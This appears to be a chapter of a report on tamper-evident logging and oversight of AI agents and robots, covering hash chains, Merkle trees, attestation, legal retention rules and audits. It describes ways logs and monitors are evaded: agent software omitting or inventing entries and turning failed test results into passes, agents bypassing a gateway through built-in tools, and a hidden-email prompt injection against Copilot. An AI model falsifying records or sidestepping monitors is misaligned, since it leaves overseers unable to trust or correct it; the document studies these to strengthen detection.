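Suppose an intruder takes over the robot after entry 500. He finds key 501 and can calculate all later keys, but he can't reverse the hash function to get key 300. If he changes entry 300, he can't make a matching tag. The trusted computer can calculate every key from the first one, so it will detect the mismatch. The intruder also can't cut the log off at entry 450 and make it look finished, because the closing entry would need key 451.

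The machine has to erase each key immediately after using it, because an intruder who arrives after it has written entry 500 but before it has replaced the key can change that entry too. From then on he can write whatever he likes or delete the whole log, although the trusted computer will still have a record that one should exist.

A dishonest operator could defeat this method by copying the starting key before the first entry. The trusted computer could also forge entries, because it can calculate the same keys. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that the public can't verify logs that rely on shared keys. Digital signatures solve that problem but require more computation. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

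Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. An intruder who wants to change one robot's history then has to change the other robots' logs too. This is less useful against a company that owns all the robots, so it would be better to exchange hashes with machines that belong to someone else.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain against an anchor, an investigator needs every entry between them. That could mean a million entries, many of them confidential. A *Merkle tree* requires far less data. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the *root*, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

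```
                       root
              /                  \
           f1–4                  f5–8
         /      \              /      \
      f1–2      f3–4        f5–6      f7–8
      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
     f1  f2    f3  f4      f5  f6    f7  f8
```

Here f3 is the hash of entry 3, and f3–4 is the hash of f3 and f4 together. The operator sends the root to the regulator as an anchor. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the operator gives an investigator the entry and three hashes: f4, f1–2 and f5–8. She then calculates

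- f3 = H(entry 3)
- f3–4 = H(f3, f4)
- f1–4 = H(f1–2, f3–4)
- root = H(f1–4, f5–8).

If her result matches the regulator's copy, the entry is genuine. This is an *inclusion proof*, and the operator doesn't have to show her any other entry.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for an entry in a log of a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 AI agent actions. That is 14 hashes, as expected, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴.

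### Consistency proofs and witnesses

Merkle trees already protect a much larger system of logs. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm a website's identity, but an issuing authority might give one to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, public logs record certificates so that anyone can look for ones that shouldn't exist. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), published by the internet standards body IETF, sets out the rules.

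When someone submits a certificate to a log, the log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the receipt can later ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, that is evidence that it isn't working correctly.

Logs also have to prove that they only add entries and never change old ones. Suppose an observer saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The log sends her three hashes: f1–4, f5–6 and f7–8. She checks that

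- H(f1–4, f5–6) equals the root she saved
- H(f1–4, H(f5–6, f7–8)) equals the new root.

Both calculations use f1–4 and f5–6, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. This is a *consistency proof*.

Consistency proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs, one for the insurer and one for the regulator. Each log could grow consistently, and the insurer and regulator wouldn't notice anything wrong until they compared roots. Independent *witnesses* can make this comparison routinely. A witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two.

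Suppose readers accept a root only if at least three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. In general, if a root needs k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both roots. If four of five signatures are required, an operator would need at least three dishonest or careless witnesses to get two conflicting roots accepted.

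Certificate Transparency also depends on people reading the logs. A website's owner can look for certificates issued in the site's name, but companies won't usually publish their robots' logs or their customers' hotel bookings. Witnesses who see only the roots can detect changed entries but not false ones. A hotel guest could check the entries about her own booking if the assistant gave her a receipt.

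### Sealed predictions

Hashes also let a company prove what its system predicted without revealing the forecast at the time. It might want to protect a trade secret, or to stop people from reacting to a forecast about them. The company

1. picks a long random number r
2. calculates c = H(r, prediction) and sends c to a timestamping authority
3. reveals r and the prediction once the outcome is known.

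Anyone can then recalculate c and compare it with the timestamped copy. The company can't change a forecast of 97% to 60%, because it would need to find another input that gives the same hash. The random number r keeps the forecast secret until the company reveals it. Without r, a competitor could hash all 101 possible whole-percentage forecasts and see which one matched.

This proves that the company made a given prediction, but it may have made others. If it seals both "clear" and "blocked" for every aisle, it will always have a correct prediction to reveal. It could also leave wrong predictions sealed. If 80 of 100 predictions are right, and the company opens those and only five of the wrong ones, its accuracy appears to be 80 out of 85, or 94%. To prevent both, each action should have one numbered prediction, and an auditor should count any unopened prediction as wrong.

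Bindschaedler and colleagues' system could store sealed predictions. It encrypts each entry's content and puts only a hash of that content in the chain. An auditor who wants to examine three entries out of a thousand receives a separate key for each of the three. But an auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. And if the company loses the encrypted content, no one can recover it from the hash.

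### Two recorders for AI agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchors on a public blockchain. Their Agent Flight Recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent used, which software versions it ran and which agent delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. It has no field for the result the agent expected, so a developer would need to add one.

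The recorder groups entries into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and links the batches:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

where M(t) is the root of batch t. It anchors only R(t), so a missing batch breaks the link between its neighbours.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten different positions and counted how often the software noticed:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchors |
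|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected every edit and deletion except those of the last entry. Without anchors, neither the chain nor the trees revealed a second version of the log, because each version was consistent on its own. The simulated attackers evidently didn't recalculate the later hashes, which would have let them escape the chain at every position, so these results are little guide to how the chain would perform against a capable attacker. Zhang warns that someone with full control of a computer can rebuild a Merkle tree too. Only the anchors would help against that kind of attacker.

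With every protection on, recording an entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper describes these totals as overhead, but a plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protections added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more because the software was also signing a message for the blockchain, and a robot's planner shouldn't wait for that.

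The recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it, or an entry that someone withholds before the software seals the batch. An operator can also postpone an anchor to gain time to change the log, so someone outside the company has to watch for late anchors.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) keeps the log on a separate machine from the agent. A gateway on that machine receives each tool call, checks who asked for it, decides whether to allow it and adds the decision to a hash chain. The agent has no credentials for the machine, so it can't edit the log. The operator can erase personal data from old entries without breaking the chain.

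Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds in tests with 15 language models. Kodathala tested the chain only with routine software checks, including edits and deletions, and doesn't report detection rates for the log under attack. Kodathala acknowledges that an operator who rewrites the whole log can escape detection unless the log has an external anchor. The gateway also shares a secret key with each user, so it could forge a user's message. The operator can therefore use the log to see what a user asked for, but not to prove it to someone who distrusts the operator.

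Kodathala also found that the gateway is easy to bypass by accident. In tests with two agent programs, some of the agents' built-in tools were still switched on, and the model used them for a sensitive action without contacting the gateway. Developers can prevent this by blocking every network route except the one through the gateway and storing all passwords in the gateway.

### Whether anchors need a blockchain

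Many computers jointly maintain a public blockchain, so no single company can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this helps when two organisations are in a dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold their anchors. For example, if one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result causes harm, either company can check the other's log against the blockchain without trusting that company's servers.

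The cost of anchoring a log depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries. The researchers estimate, from measurements on a test network and assumed prices, that 1,000 anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a major blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, one anchor a minute for a year would cost about $3.6 million on Ethereum and $1,200 on the cheaper network. One anchor can cover all the robots in a warehouse if the software combines their logs in a single Merkle tree.

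An operator that anchors its log on a blockchain still has to announce in advance which account it will use. Otherwise, it could anchor two different logs from two accounts and later point to the more convenient one. Investigators also need the log itself, which isn't on the blockchain.

For most accidents, an anchor simpler than a blockchain should be enough. A warehouse company already has an insurer and a safety regulator, and could send both a 32-byte root every minute. If it doesn't want to depend on either, it can use a timestamping authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, but didn't test how they compare with the blockchain.

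### Missing and false entries

All these methods protect entries after the software has written them. They can't show that the software recorded everything that happened, a property called *completeness*, or that the entries were true. Kelsey wrote in a 2006 email, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

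Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In the paper's example, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the firm. After examining the records, an auditor can call the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The auditor must never call a false claim supported or a true one contradicted.

Now consider two possible histories:

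- In history A, the agent sends two emails, both with approval.
- In history B, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, but its software leaves the third out of the log.

The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who has only the log must give the same verdict in both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A.

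Adding a hash chain, signatures or anchors doesn't help the auditor tell the two histories apart, because the software calculates them from the log's entries, which are the same in both. To call the claim supported, the auditor needs evidence from someone else that would be different if the third email existed.

Disproving the claim is easier. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete list of approvals doesn't include one for that email, the claim is false, no matter how many other entries are missing from the records.

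A second record may still leave questions open. In one version of Zhao's example, the agent's signed log contains three emails, while the firm's mail server recorded four from the agent's account. The fourth has no approval, but a person might have sent it from the same account. Until another record shows who sent it, the auditor can't count it as a violation.

The proof assumes that the firm may omit actions but never invents them, and that the outside record is accurate. The first assumption is generous, but dropping it would only create more histories that fit the same log. The second matters more, because a mail server that loses messages could make a false claim look true. Zhao made up the email case as a teaching example and hasn't tested the method on real records.

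### An experiment with false logs

Zhao cites an experiment that demonstrates the problem. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding agent aider so that its software kept a hash chain over its own log and wrote false entries as it ran. The software left out one of the language model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had not written in another 14.

The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the software calculated it from the false entries. The researchers had also kept a separate log of all the messages between the software and the model. By comparing this log with the agent's, they found all 14 omissions, which appeared only in the separate log, and all 14 inventions, which appeared only in the agent's log.

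This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what to look for. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for the comparison before making the logs, then altered one item in each of 66 copies. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. Earlier rules, with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, would have flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the last tool result in a run never goes back to the model.

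Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside log. Two AI models each detected 49% of the alterations in a set of 115 altered logs, but one wrongly flagged 5% of the originals and the other 20%. Another model detected 85% of the alterations but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Omissions also occurred when nobody was trying to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model's response contained several, SWE-agent rejected the response, prompted the model again, and logged neither the response nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the logs of 19 of its 28 runs were missing tool calls, either for this reason or for one other. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without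 trusting the framework's own software.

### Recording at an independent point

An outside recorder should sit where the agent's software can't avoid it. Dai and colleagues recorded at two such points, one between the software and the model and one where the software starts programs or changes files. In one set of tests, they blocked every network route except the one through the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded.

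The researchers needed both recording points to detect a more thorough falsification. They made the software change a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model or writing it in the log, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result. But the other recorder had stored the exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change.

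For a language-model agent, the link to the model is also a good place to record predictions. If the model writes "removes 12 files, all in the temporary folder" before it requests the deletion, the outside recorder saves that sentence with its time before the command runs, and the agent's software can't revise it afterwards.

A robot's planner is harder to observe because its forecasts are internal numbers that don't have to leave the robot. A developer could design the motor controller to carry out an ordinary command only after an outside recorder confirms that it has received the forecast, with an exception for emergency braking. Every ordinary movement would then have a forecast on record, though a dishonest developer could still send the recorder a different forecast from the one the planner used.

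### Comparing with other parties' records

Sometimes another organisation already has a record that an auditor can compare with the agent's log. If an agent books a hotel, for example, the bank has a record of the payment, the hotel has the booking and a mail server has the emails. The auditor can look for logged actions that are missing from these records and for recorded actions that are missing from the log, as Dai and colleagues did.

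The company that provides a language model may also keep copies of the requests sent to it and its replies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. This comparison can expose an operator who rewrites the outside log, since the operator can't change the provider's copies. It wouldn't have provided the same check in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI both provided the model and operated the agents.

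Other parties' records cover only what reaches them. The bank can confirm that the assistant paid for the Park, but it has no record of the two hotels the assistant rejected or what the assistant expected the guest to think of them.

### Hardware attestation

*Hardware attestation* lets an outsider check which software is running on a computer. As the computer starts, a security chip hashes each program that loads and combines the result with the previous value, much like a hash chain. The chip can later sign the final value together with a random number the outsider has just chosen, so the operator can't reuse an old signature. If the value matches the published recorder software, the operator has not loaded a modified version.

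In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes including a hash of the agent's recorded result in the signed message. This ties the result to the software that was running at the time. In a small test, a checking program accepted a valid signature, detected a simulated change of model, and rejected both an old signature and a false result attached to a genuine signature. However, the security chip was simulated in software and the agent's record was artificial, so the test shows only that the steps work together.

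Attestation could make it harder to leave entries out of a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using it for the gateway that receives an agent's tool calls, so that outsiders can check that nobody has switched off the recording. The agent must still be unable to act except through the gateway, because even an unmodified gateway can't record actions that bypass it.

Attestation also can't establish that an entry is true. If someone covers the robot's camera with a photograph of an empty aisle, genuine software will still record a confident forecast that the aisle is clear. Sokolov acknowledges that, with attestation, investigators must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks its signatures instead of the operator's software.

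## Who may read the logs, and how long they are kept

Even an unaltered log can't help an injured worker who isn't allowed to see it, or an investigator who asks for it after the company has deleted it. But the log may also contain information about customers, bystanders and the software's design, so giving everyone a copy would cause other harm.

### Competing claims on one log

The parties who might want the log after an accident need different parts of it, and each could misuse what it gets:

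| Party | What it needs | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Technical records from many machines, to find and fix faults | Withholding entries that show a defect; reusing customers' data |
| Deployer | Records and error rates for its own machines | Tracking how fast each employee works |
| User | Entries about her own requests, including rejected options | Reading other people's messages or copying the developer's hidden instructions |
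| Injured party | Everything from the minutes around the accident | Publishing footage of bystanders |
| Regulator | Incident reports, error rates and full records of suspected faults | Passing the data to other agencies for unrelated purposes |
| Accident investigator | Everything about one run, and the software that produced it | Leaking an early theory that turns out to be wrong |
| Independent auditor | A random sample that the auditor chooses | Passing trade secrets to a rival client |
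| Insurer | The frequency and cost of failures | Using private details to raise someone's premium |
| Court | Relevant entries that both sides can test | Putting private data in the public record |

Several parties may also hold the log. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer of a language model from the company that hosts it and the company that builds an app on it. The host and the app company both receive usage data, while the developer may receive none. A deployer that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers may be the only party with a record.

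In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't explain how or why the assistant complied. To judge whether the fix dealt with the cause, an outside investigator would need access to the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Microsoft's defences.

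### The EU's rules on logs

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the logs of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. An assistant that books hotels would not normally count as high-risk. Five articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
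| 21 | Developer | Give authorities access to those logs after a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; report serious incidents to the developer and authorities |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents to authorities and investigate them |

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, although other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this. Article 73 generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This should help investigators who want to rerun the original software.

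These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first four articles to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73, which presumably has little to apply to until those rules start. Systems already on sale when they start are exempt unless their designs later change significantly, though those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

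Articles 19, 21 and 26 also cover only logs that the company controls. If a bank builds software that uses a rented language model to rank job applicants, the bank is responsible for complying with the Act, but the model's owner may hold the records needed to explain a ranking. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, based on work with a partner bank. The bank should negotiate access to these records before it signs the contract, because it may have little leverage afterwards.

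Regulators will have stronger powers over some AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to keep data, explain its system and submit to inspections. During an inspection, officials may copy records and seal premises. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

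The Act gives an injured person much less access to logs. The AI Office may use the information it collects under these powers only to enforce the Act, which seems to rule out giving someone a log for a lawsuit. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market regulator. A person affected by a high-risk system may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but the explanation need not include the log.

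A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, is more useful to an injured person. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the company still has. The injured person usually has three years to sue, while the AI Act may allow the company to delete the log after six months.

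### Whether any law requires predictions

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor a system after its release and supervise its operation, but it does not require a record of what the system predicted. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

A regulator could argue that forecasts are necessary to identify some risks. The Act also counts predictions as outputs of an AI system, so a lender might have to log credit scores. But a robot's forecast that a worker will stay by a shelf is an internal step towards another output, the robot's movement, and a developer could reasonably conclude that logging the movement is enough.

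Article 12 lists specific fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for faces in a crowd. These systems must record when someone used them, which database they searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. They don't have to save inputs that led to no match, so an investigator could use the required log to find people the software wrongly identified, but not people it missed.

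The Act's logging rules don't apply directly to the warehouse robot or a driverless car. The Omnibus moved machinery to the list of products whose AI requirements have to come through their own safety laws. Cars and aircraft were already on that list. UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, doesn't require recording predicted paths either.

The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring that predictions be recorded. As adopted in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027 and covers autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. These machines must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The regulation doesn't mention forecasts, but a forecast that a machine used to decide whether to brake would arguably count. It requires the data only so that an authority can check whether the machine complies.

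Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires developers to log what a deployed agent did or expected, so a developer could report an incident on time and have no log of it.

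The forthcoming international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, could fill some of these gaps. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. If the EU formally adopts a version for the AI Act, developers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Omnibus cites delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

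### The missing Tesla data

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

The car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the file. A forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence of the upload. Tesla then found the file on its servers and said it had not hidden it deliberately.

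On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* set total compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

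The plaintiffs had a right to relevant evidence throughout the case, but they couldn't effectively enforce that right until they could show that the file existed. They also needed the damaged computer, a skilled expert and enough money to keep the case going for years.

A receipt would have helped. When a car uploads crash data, it could give the owner a receipt with the upload time, the file's name and its hash. The developer couldn't then plausibly deny having received the file, and a court could check that the file the developer produced was the original. The receipt would reveal no trade secrets, because it wouldn't let the owner read the file. People outside the car, like Benavides Leon and Angulo, would need another way to get the receipt, such as through the police.

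### The New York Times and OpenAI's conversation logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether the chatbot reproduced their articles. They feared that people who used ChatGPT to avoid paying for news might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
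| 13 May 2025 | A magistrate judge orders OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete |
| 26 June 2025 | The district judge leaves the order in place |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to preserve new logs ends, as a court order of 9 October confirms |
| 7 November 2025 | The magistrate judge orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details |
| 5 January 2026 | The district judge upholds that order |

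The preservation order covered most consumer conversations, including those users had asked OpenAI to delete. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements. After the duty to preserve new logs ended, OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already saved under the order. When the district judge upheld the handover in January 2026, the court had not yet decided the copyright claims.

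OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, the 20 million conversations would include about 2,000 relevant ones, give or take about 45 (√2,000), or 2%, from random variation. A sample of one million would include about 100, give or take about 10, or 10%. The smaller sample would be enough for a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, and would expose 19 million fewer conversations. The larger one is more likely to contain rare but striking examples, which matter in a trial.

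Court rules limited who could see the conversations. But even with names and account details removed, someone who asks about her illness, employer and neighbourhood may be identifiable from the text.

The Tesla plaintiffs had to prove that a file existed, while the OpenAI order required keeping millions of conversations from people who had no part in the dispute. A rule agreed beforehand about which data to keep, and for how long, might have prevented much of the trouble in both cases.

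### How long to keep the records

A company should keep a record long enough for people to notice the harm. Suppose it takes them 60 days on average, and the chance of discovery is the same every day. The share of harms still undiscovered after t days is

e^(−t/60).

By this calculation, a 30-day limit would destroy the evidence for 61% of these harms before anyone asked for it, and a 180-day limit would do so for 5%. Some harms take much longer to discover. A job applicant may not suspect that software rejected her unfairly until several colleagues compare experiences a year later.

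The warehouse robot's complete forecasts take up 2.9 gigabytes a shift, so six months of them, at one shift a day, would take about 520 gigabytes. Short summaries of the same forecasts would take 1.6 gigabytes. The company could keep the summaries for years and delete the complete forecasts sooner, except those from around the time of an accident.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer periods where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent gives financial advice or can spend a user's money. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

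OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which they normally store none of the customer's data. This protects a hospital's patients, for example, if the AI company is breached. But the provider then has no copies to check an outside log against, as Dai and colleagues did. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strict eligibility rules to reduce the risk of misuse.

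A compromise would be to seal each exchange in the same way as a prediction. The provider would keep only the hash, and the hospital would keep the exchange and the random number and could reveal both in a dispute. The hospital could still delete an exchange that would embarrass it, but the hash would show that the exchange had taken place, though not what it contained.

**Deletion requests.** EU data protection law lets people ask a company to erase data about them, but the company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. That exception is important because the user may not be the victim. If an assistant sends a defamatory email for its user, the user has a reason to ask for deletion and the person defamed has a reason to object. The company should pause routine deletion only for records connected with a known incident.

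A log can reveal how a developer's software makes decisions, which the developer may consider a trade secret. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a claim in a case about credit scores from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person who wants access.

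### Destroying a key instead of an entry

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Encryption offers a way to make the entry unreadable without breaking anything. For each entry, the software

1. creates a new random key k(i)
2. encrypts the entry to get c(i) = Encrypt(k(i), entry i)
3. calculates the chain from the encrypted text: h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, c(i))
4. stores the key separately from the log.

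To erase the entry, the operator destroys k(i). Nobody can read c(i) any more, but it hasn't changed, so the chain still passes every check. This also makes the entry unreadable in old backups of the log, as long as nobody has kept a copy of the key.

A separate key for each entry takes 32 bytes, or 32 megabytes for a million entries. Alternatively, the software can calculate all of one user's keys from a single secret key K:

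k(i) = H(K, i).

If she closes her account, the operator destroys K and every k(i) it has stored, which erases all her entries. Destroying only k(300) would not erase entry 300, because the operator could calculate that key again from K.

Zhang proposes keys for each person or organisation but hasn't built this part of the system. Kodathala built a gateway that instead encrypts stored data under one master key, then clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and decisions. The gateway records each round of clearing in the chain, so an auditor can see that it happened. The master key would still open any old backup of the encrypted contents, so the operator has to clear its backups too.

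Someone can also guess the contents of a short entry, such as a diagnosis, and check the guess against the hash that remains. As with sealed predictions, the software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the contents.

An operator could misuse erasure to destroy evidence. One protection is to split each key so that neither the operator nor an outside custodian can read the entry alone. The software picks a random string of bits, a, and calculates the other part, b, by comparing a with the key. Each bit of b is 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match:

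- key: 1011
- a: 0110
- b: 1101.

Anyone with both parts can recover the key by comparing them in the same way, but either part alone looks random. Losing either part, however, destroys the entry. If the operator might want to destroy entries, the custodian should hold a complete copy of the keys for a short period after any accident. The custodian could then read those entries, so the operator and its customers would have to trust it for that period.

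### Revealing part of an entry

An investigator who wants the robot's forecast doesn't need to know whose parcel it was carrying. To separate them, the software hashes each field of the entry with its own random number, then hashes the results together:

f(j) = H(r(j), field j)

entry hash = H(f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4)).

Suppose the fields are the time, the forecast, the plan and the customer's name. The operator reveals the first three fields with their random numbers, but only the hash f(4) for the name. The investigator calculates the first three hashes herself, combines them with f(4) and checks whether the result matches the entry hash in the log. If it does, she knows the operator hasn't changed the fields she can see. Without the random number r(4), she can't test a list of names to find the customer.

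The investigator should choose which entries to see. If she asks for "the relevant entries", the operator might leave out the one in which the robot detected the worker. If she asks for every entry from 14:01:30 to 14:02:30, a gap in the numbering will show that something is missing.

The same tools allow *tiered access*, in which each reader sees only what their job requires. The public could see how many accidents the robots had, an insurer could see error rates, and an investigator could see the complete record of the minute around one accident. For the most sensitive material, such as the model itself, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's offices or through a restricted connection. The log should also record who read each entry, since a leak is otherwise hard to trace.

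Redacted reports are a simpler version of tiered access, but a reader can't tell whether the missing parts matter. California's SB 53 requires developers who redact their published safety documents to explain why and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for incident reports would let a regulator check the redactions later.

### Whether protection from blame makes records more honest

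Aviation separates accident investigation from blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. U.S. law bars the use of the NTSB's official accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages and restricts access to cockpit voice recordings. People involved in an accident can still sue and gather their own evidence.

There is some evidence that this approach makes people more willing to report mistakes. In 2001, Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected them from punishment if they did. According to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, reports there rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law introduced both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much the protection contributed. Many of the new reports may also have been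 about minor events.

Keeping lawyers from reading a report may make a controller more honest, but it won't change the forecasts a robot saves. People at the company still decide what the robot records, and if every stored forecast could appear in a lawsuit, a developer might choose not to store any.

The law should require developers to store the logs. It could then protect what people say to investigators, and perhaps the company's own analysis of its mistakes, from being used in court, while letting an injured person use the logs as evidence. Protecting the logs too would be much harsher on victims of AI accidents than aviation's rules are on passengers, because the developer may hold the only copy.

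Stein and colleagues warn that complete confidentiality between companies and regulators can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. They also note that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that access rules aren't enough without a capable investigator and someone who acts on the findings.

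### Independent audits

Audits can take place before any accident. In *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), Gregory Falco and colleagues proposed that independent auditors check whether the developers of highly automated systems assessed risks beforehand, whether the systems keep an audit trail, and whether they follow local law. They argued that voluntary principles were too costly to put into practice and too hard to enforce. An auditor can read confidential records and publish only a conclusion, much as a financial auditor does.

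One objection is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI invited the outside investigators and redacted parts of their report.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment to test a solution. For one group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as meeting the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

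The researchers could repeat the measurements because a chimney was still there to test. An AI auditor would similarly need a second source to compare with the developer's log. The AI Office will at least be able to choose its own auditors and recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules.

Another objection is that a good audit can give false reassurance. An auditor who samples 300 runs and finds no serious failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A company that runs a million tasks a month could still have thousands of serious failures a month. The auditor should publish the sample size and the failure rate that the sample can rule out.

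### A user's right to the agent's history

Under the proposals so far, users depend on someone else to read the log. Zhang argues that people have a *Right to History*, meaning they are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own computers. This right extends the idea that people may see data about them to a record of what software did on their behalf.

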